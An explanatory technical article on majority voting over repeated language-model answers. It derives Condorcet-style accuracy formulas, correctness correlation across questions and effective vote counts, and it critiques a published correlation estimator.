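# Majority voting over repeated language-model answers, and how correlated errors limit its gains

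## Why should asking a model the same question several times help?

Majority voting can improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The user asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. Google's Gemini Ultra reached a record score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in this way. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model answered each question 32 times and gave the majority answer as its response. The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet argued that if voters are each right somewhat more often than wrong, and err independently, the majority of a large enough group will almost never be wrong. Repeated answers from a single model fit the independence condition badly, because a model that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again.

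### Sampling, extraction and the vote

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it yields the same text on every run and voting over repeated runs can't help. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less likely tokens more probable, and setting it to zero makes sampling the same as greedy decoding. One different token early on can change the whole chain of reasoning. Here, an *attempt* means one answer sampled from the model with fresh randomness.

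Two attempts rarely match word for word, so a program has to extract a final answer from each before counting votes. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave the model worked examples that all ended with "The answer is" followed by the answer. For arithmetic, their parser took the first number after that phrase; for commonsense questions, it took everything after it. The vote ignores the reasoning that led to the answer. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, gave 40 because it left out the second stop. One sampled attempt subtracted both distances from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both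 got 25, so they counted as two votes for the same answer.

Suppose five attempts at this problem came out as 25, 25, 40, 45 and 35. No answer has more than half of the votes, so a strict majority rule returns nothing. A plurality rule returns the most frequent answer, 25, which is correct even though it has only two of the five votes. If three of the five had been 40, both rules would have returned the wrong answer. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) shows from the formal definitions that the two rules are equivalent when there are only two possible answers, since whichever answer leads also has more than half of the votes, except in a tie. In the language-model literature, "majority vote" usually means plurality. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the name for a formula that picks the answer with the highest count, whatever its share. The mathematics below concerns the strict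 version, which succeeds when more than half of the attempts are correct. Its success rate is a cautious estimate of plurality's, because a correct answer with more than half of the votes wins under either rule, and a correct answer can also win under plurality with fewer votes.

### Self-consistency

Wang and colleagues' method, self-consistency, built on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They reasoned that a hard problem has many lines of reasoning that lead to its one right answer, while mistaken reasoning tends to produce different answers, so agreement among attempts is a sign of correctness. The method needs no extra training and no second model to grade the answers.

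The best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, where PaLM-540B solved 56.5% with a single greedy chain of thought and 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled chains. Voting helped across four model families, but the size of the gain varied widely. On GSM8K, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 went from 4.1% to 7.3%. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, PaLM-540B went from 79.0% to 86.6%.

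These comparisons set a vote among *sampled* chains against one *greedy* chain, which can be more accurate than a single sampled chain. For UL2 on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, Wang and colleagues report 23.6% accuracy for greedy decoding, 19.7% (give or take 2.5 points) for one sampled chain, and 25.3% for a vote over ten sampled chains. The vote gained less than 2 points over greedy decoding but more than 5 over a single sampled chain. The theory concerns the second comparison, whose baseline is the *per-attempt accuracy* p, the share of single attempts that are correct, averaged over all questions.

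Stronger models have less room to improve on these older benchmarks. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of the MATH-500 competition problems with one reasoning chain and 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times as many tokens. Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 was, in the words of Swetz and Barnett, in *Mathematical Treasures*, a "pioneering work" in applying probability to social issues. Its result on juries now has many descendants, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) surveys. The original rests on three assumptions:

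- **Two outcomes.** The group chooses between two options, such as guilty and innocent, and exactly one is correct.
- **Equal competence.** Every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
- **Independence.** Whether one voter is right carries no information about whether another is.

Given these, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and it approaches certainty.

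To apply this to a model, replace voters with attempts and write q for the *success probability* of a question, the chance that one attempt at that particular question is correct. Let the number of attempts be odd, N = 2n+1, so that no tie can occur. A majority then needs at least n+1 correct attempts, and the probability of getting one is a sum of binomial terms:

$$P_n(q)=\sum_{j=n+1}^{2n+1}\binom{2n+1}{j}\,q^{j}(1-q)^{2n+1-j}$$

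Each term is the probability that exactly j attempts are correct. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose those j attempts, and the powers give the probability that one particular choice is correct and the rest are wrong. With three attempts and q = 0.7, exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441 and all three with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so the vote is right with probability 0.784.

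The formula does not make it obvious that more votes help. The neatest proof asks what two extra votes can change, and both Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, and Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, set it out. Going from 2n+1 attempts to 2n+3 raises the number needed for a majority from n+1 to n+2. If n−1 or fewer of the original attempts were correct, even two more correct ones leave the total short. If n+2 or more were correct, the majority is already safe. The outcome can change only when the count stands right at the boundary:

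- With exactly n correct, the old vote was wrong, and the new one is right if both extra attempts are correct, which has probability q².
- With exactly n+1 correct, the old vote was right, and the new one is wrong if both extra attempts are wrong, which has probability (1−q)².

The change in accuracy is the probability of a rescue minus the probability of a loss:

$$P_{n+1}(q)-P_n(q)=\binom{2n+1}{n}q^{n}(1-q)^{n+1}\cdot q^2-\binom{2n+1}{n+1}q^{n+1}(1-q)^{n}\cdot(1-q)^2$$

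The two binomial coefficients are equal, since choosing which n attempts are correct is the same as choosing which n+1 are wrong. Taking out the common factors leaves q − (1−q) = 2q − 1, and so

$$P_{n+1}(q)=P_n(q)+(2q-1)\,\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{n+1}$$

The last term is the change in accuracy from adding two votes. Its other factors are positive for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so it has the same sign as 2q − 1. Each additional pair of votes therefore raises accuracy if q is above one half, lowers it if q is below one half, and leaves it unchanged if q is exactly one half. Liu also shows that each step is smaller than the one before, so the early votes matter most. For q above one half, Shteingart and colleagues prove that the steps add up to exactly 1 − q. Since accuracy with a single vote is q, it approaches 1 as votes are added.

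The table gives the accuracy of the vote for four values of q.

| Attempts | q = 0.4 | q = 0.55 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.575 | 0.784 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.593 | 0.837 | 0.991 |
| 7 | 0.290 | 0.608 | 0.874 | 0.997 |
| 9 | 0.267 | 0.621 | 0.901 | 0.999 |

Even numbers of votes are missing because they add no accuracy. If a coin toss settles ties, four votes are exactly as accurate as three. Liu explains this by deleting one of the four votes at random. A clear majority remains a majority, and a two–two tie becomes a right or a wrong majority with equal probability, as with the coin toss.

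### Independence is not enough

The attempts in the first column are as independent as those in the others, but taking a majority vote over nine of them lowers the chance of being right from 40% to about 27%. Independence makes the majority settle reliably on the more likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) therefore includes two conditions in its explanation of why voting works: the voters' errors should be uncorrelated, and each voter should do better than a random guess.

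Self-consistency can help even where the theorem predicts it should fail. It raised UL2's accuracy on GSM8K from 4.1% with a greedy chain to 7.3%. If every problem were a yes-or-no question on which UL2 had about a 4% chance, a vote over 40 attempts would almost never be right. The theorem's other two assumptions fail here. Wrong answers to an arithmetic problem can scatter over many numbers, so the correct one may lead with far fewer than half of the votes. The 4.1% is also an average over questions, so the model may have almost no chance on most of them and a good chance on a few, where voting can help.

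### Errors that repeat

Three recent papers do not rule out a gain from voting, perhaps a large one, when errors are correlated. They support weaker statements than the claim, often made alongside the theorem, that voting gains accuracy *only* when errors are decorrelated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves that, if correlation persists, adding voters does not by itself guarantee a more reliable majority. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), positive dependence between voters leaves some error however large the committee grows. *Odds Law* (2026) has the strongest wording, calling diversity, meaning conditionally independent errors, "a requirement for unbounded amplification". That requirement applies to unlimited gains, and the paper also proves that voting still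 converges to the truth, only more slowly, as long as the influences voters share never push them below an even chance.

One model's answers to the same question are likely to have correlated errors, even though each attempt uses fresh randomness and none influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that secret ballots likewise don't make jurors' votes independent. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lies convincingly, many of them will make the same mistake. Attempts by one model have far more in common than jurors do, because they share the same weights, training data and question wording.

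For one fixed question, the attempts are independent draws with the same success probability q, so the binomial formula holds exactly. Over a set of questions with different values of q, the attempts become dependent. A wrong first attempt suggests that the question has a low q, which makes a wrong second attempt more likely. The correctness correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the correlation between two attempts' right-or-wrong scores over the set.

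In some uses, a model gives nearly the same answer every time. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to emulate individual voters, with five runs per voter. The five runs of Claude, Anthropic's model, agreed with one another for 99.3–99.6% of voters, and those of Meta's Llama for 84–90%. On the paper's measure of interest, the error for the worst-represented group of voters, five runs were statistically indistinguishable from one.

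Reasoning problems leave more room for voting to help. On SVAMP, PaLM-540B's greedy chain solved 79.0% of the problems, while the most common of 40 sampled answers was right on 86.6%, a gain of 7.6 points. If the sampled attempts had met Condorcet's assumptions, a vote over 40 of them would have been right on more than 99% of the problems, even with each attempt right only 70% of the time. The actual result was far lower because the attempts were nowhere near independent across the set.

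## What does it mean for attempts by one model to be correlated?

Attempts at a fixed question are independent of each other. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, meaning independence given the question. Attempts are correlated only across a set of questions with different values of q.

Suppose a model has q = 0.9 on half of the questions in a set and q = 0.5 on the other half, so its per-attempt accuracy p is 0.7. Someone picks a question at random, without knowing which half it comes from, and looks at two attempts. If the first attempt is right, the question probably comes from the easier half, and the second attempt is right with probability 0.757. If the first is wrong, the question probably comes from the harder half, and the second is right with probability 0.567. The difference between these two probabilities, 0.19, is the correctness correlation ρ. Someone who already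 knew which half the question came from would learn nothing about the second attempt from the first.

Independent attempts by one model can still be very similar. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, gave 165 models trivial prompts, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100, and repeated each prompt 15 or 30 times at temperature 1. For the median combination of model, task and language, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies. The replies agreed because the models put most of their probability on one answer, which can happen without any reply influencing another.

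Jury theorists use the same idea for human voters who share evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the classical assumption of independent voters as "notoriously violated". *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* assumes instead that votes are independent given the "decision problem", which includes all their common causes. For repeated attempts by one model, the decision problem is everything that stays the same between attempts.

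### Deriving the correlation

Score an attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Pick a question at random, make two attempts at it, and call their scores B₁ and B₂. The average of either score is the average of q, which is p. Given the question, both attempts are right with probability q × q, so over the whole set they are both right with probability E[q²], where E stands for the average over questions. The covariance of the two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

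$$\mathrm{Cov}(B_1,B_2)=E[q^2]-p^2=\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

A score that is always 0 or 1 equals its own square, so its variance is p − p², or p(1−p). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}$$

Conditional independence enters this argument only once, in the step that multiplies q by q. Adding and subtracting E[q²] in p − p² then splits the variance of a single score into two parts:

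$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}(q)+E[q(1-q)]$$

Var(q) measures how much q varies between questions, and E[q(1−q)] measures how much attempts at the same question vary by chance, on average. The correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. In the example above, differences between questions contribute 0.04 and chance contributes 0.17, for a total of 0.21, so the correlation is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, as before.

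When the attempts use fresh randomness, ρ cannot be negative because a variance cannot be negative. Scoring errors as 1 and correct answers as 0, instead of the reverse, leaves the correlation unchanged.

The formula also makes ρ depend on both the model and the set of questions. Suppose a model has q = 0.7 on every question in a set, so that ρ = 0, and we add an equal number of questions that it can never solve. Now p is 0.35, the variance of q is 0.1225, and ρ is 0.54, although the model has not changed. A correlation measured on one benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to another, and a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions tends to give a high ρ.

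### Two models with the same accuracy

One attempt per question is enough to estimate p but not ρ. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) illustrates this with two extreme cases with the same accuracy. With p = 0.7, the even model has q = 0.7 on every question, and the all-or-nothing model is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the other 30%.

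| | Even model | All-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one attempt | 70% | 70% |
| Var(q) | 0 | 0.21 |
| E[q(1−q)] | 0.21 | 0 |
| Correlation ρ | 0 | 1 |
| Both of two attempts right | 49% | 70% |
| Exactly one right | 42% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 30% |
| Majority vote over three attempts | 78.4% | 70% |

The even model satisfies Condorcet's assumptions, so each extra pair of votes raises its accuracy. Voting doesn't help the all-or-nothing model, because all its attempts at a question have the same result. Two attempts per question are enough to tell the models apart, because the even model often gets one right and one wrong, which the all-or-nothing model never does.

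The picture of one q per question follows from a general theorem by Bruno de Finetti. A sequence of right-or-wrong results is called *exchangeable* if the order of the results doesn't affect its probability, so that right-right-wrong is exactly as probable as right-wrong-right. De Finetti's theorem states that any exchangeable sequence that could go on forever behaves as if chance first picked a value of q and then produced each result independently, with probability q of being right. Both conditions are reasonable for repeated samples from the same model with the same prompt, because we have no reason to think that the tenth attempt differs from the first, and we can always draw another. Liu builds a theory of majority voting on this theorem.

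Results in an exchangeable sequence cannot be negatively correlated if the sequence could continue forever, but they can be in a short sequence. For example, suppose exactly one of two results is always right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Their order carries no information, so they are exchangeable, and their correlation is −1. A third result would also be either right or wrong, so it could not disagree with both of them, and the pattern cannot continue.

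De Finetti's theorem describes success probabilities that vary from question to question. Liu points out that in a jury whose members differ in ability, the probability instead varies from voter to voter on the same question.

### Dependence that remains given the question

Some ways of producing several answers do make one attempt depend on another, even at a fixed question. The covariance of the scores then has an extra term:

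$$\mathrm{Cov}(B_1,B_2)=\mathrm{Var}(q)+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(B_1,B_2\mid \text{question})\big]$$

The last term is zero when each answer is sampled freshly and separately. Liu names three practices that can make it nonzero: feedback between calls, reuse of hidden state on the server, and correlated decoding.

Feedback means giving the model earlier answers of its own before it writes the next one. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two versions, one that keeps the whole history in the model's context and one that keeps only the latest answer. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a majority vote over separate attempts did better than sequential sampling for all three models. Niculae (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, used feedback to get more varied solutions. Both of the non-independent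 methods tested gave more variety in wording and in the flow of calculation than separate sampling did. With feedback, the binomial formula no longer describes the number of correct attempts, because a later attempt's chance of success depends on the earlier answers.

Reuse on the server or in the user's own software is easier to overlook. Many programs keep a cache, a store of earlier responses, to save money. Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* that a typical cache, such as the one in the LangChain framework, stores one response for each prompt and returns it whenever that prompt comes up again. A user who asks for five votes through such a cache gets the same response five times. Dai and colleagues propose a cache that stores a sequence of separate responses to each prompt and lets the programmer specify whether a given step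 should reuse old responses or take ones it hasn't used yet.

Unlike replaying a finished answer, prefix caching does not break the independence of attempts. It saves the model's intermediate computation on the prompt so that the server need not repeat it, but the model still samples each answer afresh.

Correlated decoding changes the random numbers used to sample the attempts. *Arithmetic Sampling* (2022) assigns each possible text an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals the text's probability, so picking a point picks a text. One randomly chosen point gives an ordinary sample from the model. The method instead picks several points together and spreads them apart, so the resulting texts tend to differ. Each attempt still succeeds with probability q, but the attempts are no longer independent given the question, and their covariance at that question can be negative. This can push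 the total correlation below the value that Var(q) alone would give.

A document or prompt that all the attempts share can make them correlated even though no attempt affects another. Suppose a search tool fetches one document for each question, and every attempt at the question reads it. The model has a 0.9 chance of success with a good document and a 0.3 chance with a misleading one. If half of the questions get a misleading document, attempts at the same question will tend to fail together, although they are still independent given the question and its document. The document changes q, the chance of success on a question, to 0.9 on some questions and 0.3 on others. The average success rate p is then 0.6, and the correlation ρ between attempts at the same question is 0.375.

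Now suppose that each attempt fetches its own document at random, with the same even odds. Every attempt at every question then succeeds with probability 0.6, so ρ falls to zero and p is unchanged. Liu treats prompt wording the same way. In one experiment, each call used a wording chosen at random from eight versions of the same yes-or-no question. The calls remained independent, with a common q equal to the average over the eight wordings. So the "question" in "independent given the question" has to include everything the attempts share and exclude whatever is drawn separately for each one.

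### Measuring the correlation with two attempts

Nobody can observe q directly, but two attempts at each question are enough to estimate ρ, provided that someone has the correct answers. Sort the questions by how many of the two attempts were right. Here is an invented example with 200 questions:

| Result of the two attempts | Questions | Share | Expected share if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 60% | 49% |
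| Exactly one right | 40 | 20% | 42% |
| Both wrong | 40 | 20% | 9% |

The per-attempt accuracy is the share of questions with both right plus half the share with exactly one right, or 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The share with both right estimates E[q²]. Subtracting p² gives the variance of q, 0.6 − 0.49 = 0.11, and dividing by p(1−p) gives ρ = 0.11/0.21 = 0.52. The same answer comes from the rate of disagreement. Two attempts disagree with probability 2E[q(1−q)], so

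$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{share with exactly one right}}{2p(1-p)}=1-\frac{0.20}{0.42}=0.52$$

In this version, the numerator is how often the two attempts disagreed, and the denominator is how often they would disagree if ρ were zero.

The number of questions limits the precision of the estimate. With 200 questions split as in the table, the standard error is about 0.07, so the data are compatible with any value from roughly 0.4 to 0.65. More attempts at the same 200 questions would help only up to a point, because they improve only the estimate of each q. Liu used 8,192 questions per setting and got standard errors between 0.003 and 0.012.

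Liu's published counts show how much real cases can differ. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts using the formulas above. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Model, task and temperature | Questions | Both right | One right | Both wrong | p | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
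| Llama 3.1-8B, QQP, 2.0 | 6,144 | 2,868 | 2,310 | 966 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K, 0.7 | 496 | 441 | 23 | 32 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QNLI, 0.2 | 8,192 | 6,869 | 51 | 1,272 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Qwen3-14B gets about 9% of its attempts at the GSM8K word problems wrong, but when one attempt is wrong, the other attempt at the same problem is also wrong 74% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B comes close to the all-or-nothing model, with one attempt right and the other wrong on only 51 of 8,192 questions. The three rows differ in model, task and temperature, so we can't tell from them which of these explains the differences in correlation.

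With more than two attempts per question, we can also estimate ρ from the spread of the results. If ρ is zero, the share of correct answers among N attempts varies from question to question by chance alone, with variance p(1−p)/N. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (N−1)ρ. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, used this to study seven openly available models, each of which judged ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the variance was 8.24 times what independent judgments would have produced, so 1 + 9ρ = 8.24 and ρ = 0.80. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on the benchmark's balanced half, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

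Zhang and Martinez calculated these figures separately for items where the answer was correct and items where it was not. Within each group, accepting the answer is either always right or always wrong, so the correlation between judgments is the same as the correctness correlation. Judgments are still correlated within these groups, so knowing the true label does not make them independent. A standard statistical method assumes they are independent given the label, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value from human labels in none of 42 settings. Two incorrect answers can fool a judge to very different degrees, so q varies even among items with the same label. The models' own ratings of item difficulty accounted for little of this variation, between 0% and 35% of the excess.

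All these methods assume that each attempt is newly generated. Liu broke this assumption by putting a cache in front of Qwen3-14B on 128 problems, so that each response appeared three times in a row. The first two attempts at every problem were therefore identical, which would make ρ look like exactly 1. Predictions from those two attempts missed the accuracy of voting over more attempts by up to 0.78 percentage points. Anyone who measures a correlation near 1 should therefore check for replayed responses before concluding that the model is that consistent.

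### An estimator that can't fail to be negative

Some published evidence appears to contradict the high correlations above. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports 19 estimates of ρ for language models on olympiad-style problems, all of them negative. In the paper's experiments in the AIMO 3 mathematics competition, giving different prompts to different attempts did not reliably improve the score. Nitarach offers the negative estimates as a reason, arguing that diverse prompts "cannot decorrelate what is already at or below zero."

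Nitarach's estimator works on one question at a time. If v of the N attempts at a question are correct, it sets p̂ = v/N and calculates

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)}-\hat p^{2}}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

The result depends only on N. The following proof is this reference's own calculation. Put v/N in place of p̂ and bring the numerator over a common denominator:

$$\frac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)}-\frac{v^2}{N^2}=\frac{v\,[N(v-1)-v(N-1)]}{N^2(N-1)}=-\frac{v(N-v)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

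The denominator of the estimator is p̂(1−p̂) = v(N−v)/N². Dividing cancels v(N−v)/N² and leaves

$$\hat\rho=-\frac{1}{N-1}$$

The result does not depend on the number of correct attempts. A question with one correct attempt out of eight and a question with seven correct out of eight both give −1/7, as would eight coin tosses that didn't all land the same way.

The reported estimates match this formula in every case:

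| Attempts N | −1/(N−1) | Reported value | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 11 |
| 5 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 2 |
| 8 | −0.143 | −0.143 | 2 |
| 11 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 1 |
| 16 | −0.067 | −0.067 | 2 |

Nitarach does not list N = 7 and N = 11 separately, but the reported values imply them, presumably because some of the planned 8 or 16 attempts at those questions gave no usable answer. None of the 19 estimates is evidence of the sign of ρ. The paper treats the eleven estimates from three attempts as evidence of its sign but not its size, because −0.500 is the lowest possible value with three attempts. The reported averages, −0.122 for the estimates with seven or more attempts and −0.348 for all 19, reflect only how many attempts each question received.

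The negative sign comes from drawing without replacement. The first term of the numerator is the probability that two different attempts, picked at random from the N on record, are both correct. After one correct attempt is picked, v−1 correct ones remain among N−1, which is a smaller share than v among N, so a correct first pick makes a correct second pick less likely. This holds however the model produced the attempts. The value −1/(N−1) is the lowest correlation that N exchangeable scores can have, since anything lower would give their total a negative variance.

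For the invented table of 200 questions, with N = 2, the method gives an estimate of −1 for each of the 40 questions with exactly one correct attempt. It gives no estimate for the other 160, because p̂ is 0 or 1 for those questions and the formula divides by zero. The average of the within-question estimates is therefore −1, although the correlation over the whole set is 0.52.

Nitarach, like anyone using this formula, had to leave out every question on which the attempts were all right or all wrong. These omissions matter as much as the algebra, because the questions a model consistently gets right or wrong contribute most to a high ρ. For the all-or-nothing model, whose correlation is 1, no questions would be left.

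The first term of the formula is sound, since Liu shows that v(v−1)/(N(N−1)), averaged over questions, is an unbiased estimate of E[q²]. But the formula then wrongly subtracts the square of that same question's p̂, whereas the definition of ρ uses the square of p, the accuracy over the whole set. The corrected calculation averages both v(v−1)/(N(N−1)) and p̂ over all the questions, including those with every attempt right or every attempt wrong, before subtracting and dividing. With two attempts per question, this is exactly the calculation from the two-attempt table.

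Nitarach also attributes the negative values to wrong answers being scattered over many different numbers, so that two attempts rarely make the same mistake. Scattered mistakes can help a plurality vote, but they can't affect ρ, because every wrong answer scores 0. The experiments with different prompts are separate evidence and don't depend on the estimator. The 19 estimates alone don't show whether errors in AIMO 3 were correlated. Determining that would take the full record of right and wrong attempts on all the problems.

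## How accurate is a majority vote when every pair of attempts is equally correlated?

Fresh attempts by one model are exchangeable, so every pair has the same correlation, ρ. Equal correlation is a strong assumption for a human jury, because two jurors may have a profession or read a newspaper that a third juror does not.

Together, p and ρ determine how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question, but not how often it exceeds one half, which is the accuracy of a majority vote. A common shortcut assumes that this share is normally distributed. Three exact models make other assumptions, and with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3 they give three-vote accuracies of 75.9%, 73.2% and 70.8%.

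### The variance of the vote share

Suppose a model makes N attempts at a randomly chosen question and S of them are correct. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Each of the N scores has variance p(1−p), and each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs has covariance ρp(1−p). The vote share is S/N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N²:

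$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{S}{N}\right)=\frac{Np(1-p)+N(N-1)\rho\,p(1-p)}{N^2}=\frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}{N}$$

Splitting the fraction separates the part that more attempts can reduce from the part that they cannot:

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{S}{N}\right)=\rho\,p(1-p)+\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{N}$$

The first term, Var(q), is the variation between questions and does not depend on N. The second term is the chance variation among attempts at the same question, which shrinks as N grows. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.063 + 0.147/N, so it is 0.21 for one attempt and cannot fall below 0.063.

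The share of N independent votes would have variance p(1−p)/N. The *effective number of votes*, N_eff, is the number of independent votes whose share would vary as much as that of the N correlated ones. Setting p(1−p)/N_eff equal to the variance above gives

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, and the standard reference is Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on sampling. It corrects for clustered samples, since ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers do. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the same correction to teams of language-model agents. The correction also applies to the repeated judgments by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b described earlier. The average of ten judgments had 8.24 times the variance it would have had if they were independent,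 so the ten were worth 10/8.24, or about 1.2, independent votes.

At ρ = 0.3, 8 attempts count as 2.6 votes and 64 attempts as 3.2, so the last 56 attempts add only about 0.6 of a vote. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N gives N_eff = 1/(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. At ρ = 0.3, then, no number of attempts counts as more than about 3.3 votes.

The table adds the three correlations calculated earlier from Liu's counts.

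| Model and task | ρ | 3 attempts | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, duplicate questions | 0.17 | 2.24 | 3.65 | 5.47 | 5.88 |
| Illustration | 0.30 | 1.88 | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-14B, grade-school math | 0.71 | 1.24 | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question–answer matching | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The ceiling exists only if ρ stays the same as N grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna prove that N_eff can keep growing in proportion to N only if the correlation shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. That could happen in a team whose members interact differently as it grows, but it cannot happen with fresh attempts by one model, because ρ = Var(q)/(p(1−p)) depends only on the model and the questions.

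Bertalanič and Fortuna also write that independent sampling has ρ = 0 by construction, and so N_eff = N. This is true of attempts at one fixed question but not of attempts across a benchmark, as their own measurements show. They collected up to 30 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B, with no communication between attempts, and calculated an effective number of answers from their variety. On 724 hard multiple-choice questions, the fitted curve levelled off at about 1.1. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with numerical answers, the variety kept growing slowly because wrong answers can be many different numbers, but the correlation between right-or-wrong scores still imposed a ceiling.

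N_eff describes variance, so a majority vote over 64 attempts with an N_eff of 3.2 may not be exactly as accurate as a vote over 3.2 independent attempts. Converting variance into accuracy requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### The normal approximation

The usual assumption is that the vote share follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. Its mean is p, and its standard deviation is the square root of p(1−p)/N_eff. A majority vote is right when the share exceeds one half, and one half lies (p−½) below the mean. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation gives the formula that Bertalanič and Fortuna use:

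$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{(p-\tfrac12)\sqrt{N_{\mathrm{eff}}}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. For nine attempts with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, N_eff is 2.65. The argument of Φ is 0.2 × 1.63/0.458 = 0.71, so the approximate accuracy is 76.1%. As N grows without limit, N_eff reaches 3.33 and the approximation reaches 78.7%.

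The formula is convenient and shows the right general tendency, but it is inaccurate when N_eff is small, and correlation keeps N_eff small however many attempts there are. For a single attempt with p = 0.7, it gives 66.9% instead of 70%. With ρ = 1, all the attempts at a question have the same result, so the vote is right 70% of the time, but the formula gives 66.9% for every N.

It also treats odd and even numbers of attempts alike. At ρ = 0.3 it predicts that adding an eighth attempt raises accuracy from 75.5% to 75.8%. The true gain is zero if a coin toss settles ties, because the argument for independent votes, which deletes one vote at random from an even number, also holds for exchangeable votes.

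The bell-curve approximation has its most serious weakness at large N. The central limit theorem justifies it for independent votes, and it improves as they accumulate, but it need not improve when votes are correlated. As N grows, the vote share on each question approaches that question's q, so the shares across many questions take on whatever distribution q has. A normal distribution with mean 0.7 and variance 0.063 puts about 12% of its probability above 1, which is impossible for a success probability.

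Bertalanič and Fortuna report that predicting accuracy from effective votes worked well on multiple-choice questions, but was off by up to about 7 percentage points for teams that mixed different models. An error of that size is often larger than the whole gain from voting.

### Common shock

The exact models specify the full distribution of results instead of approximating it with a bell curve. P_N(p) is the accuracy of a majority vote over N independent attempts, each right with probability p, as given by Condorcet's binomial sum. If each question has its own probability q that an attempt is right, and the attempts at it are independent, the vote's accuracy over the whole set is the average of P_N(q) over questions. The models differ only in how q varies across questions, except the third, in which the votes need not come from any such q.

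The simplest is the common-shock model, which Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use for parallel samples from one model. With probability ρ, a single draw, right with probability p, decides all N attempts. Otherwise each attempt gets its own independent draw. Two attempts are then both right with probability ρp + (1−ρ)p². Subtracting p² leaves ρp(1−p), so the correlation is exactly ρ. The accuracy of the vote follows directly:

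$$\text{accuracy}=\rho\,p+(1-\rho)\,P_N(p)$$

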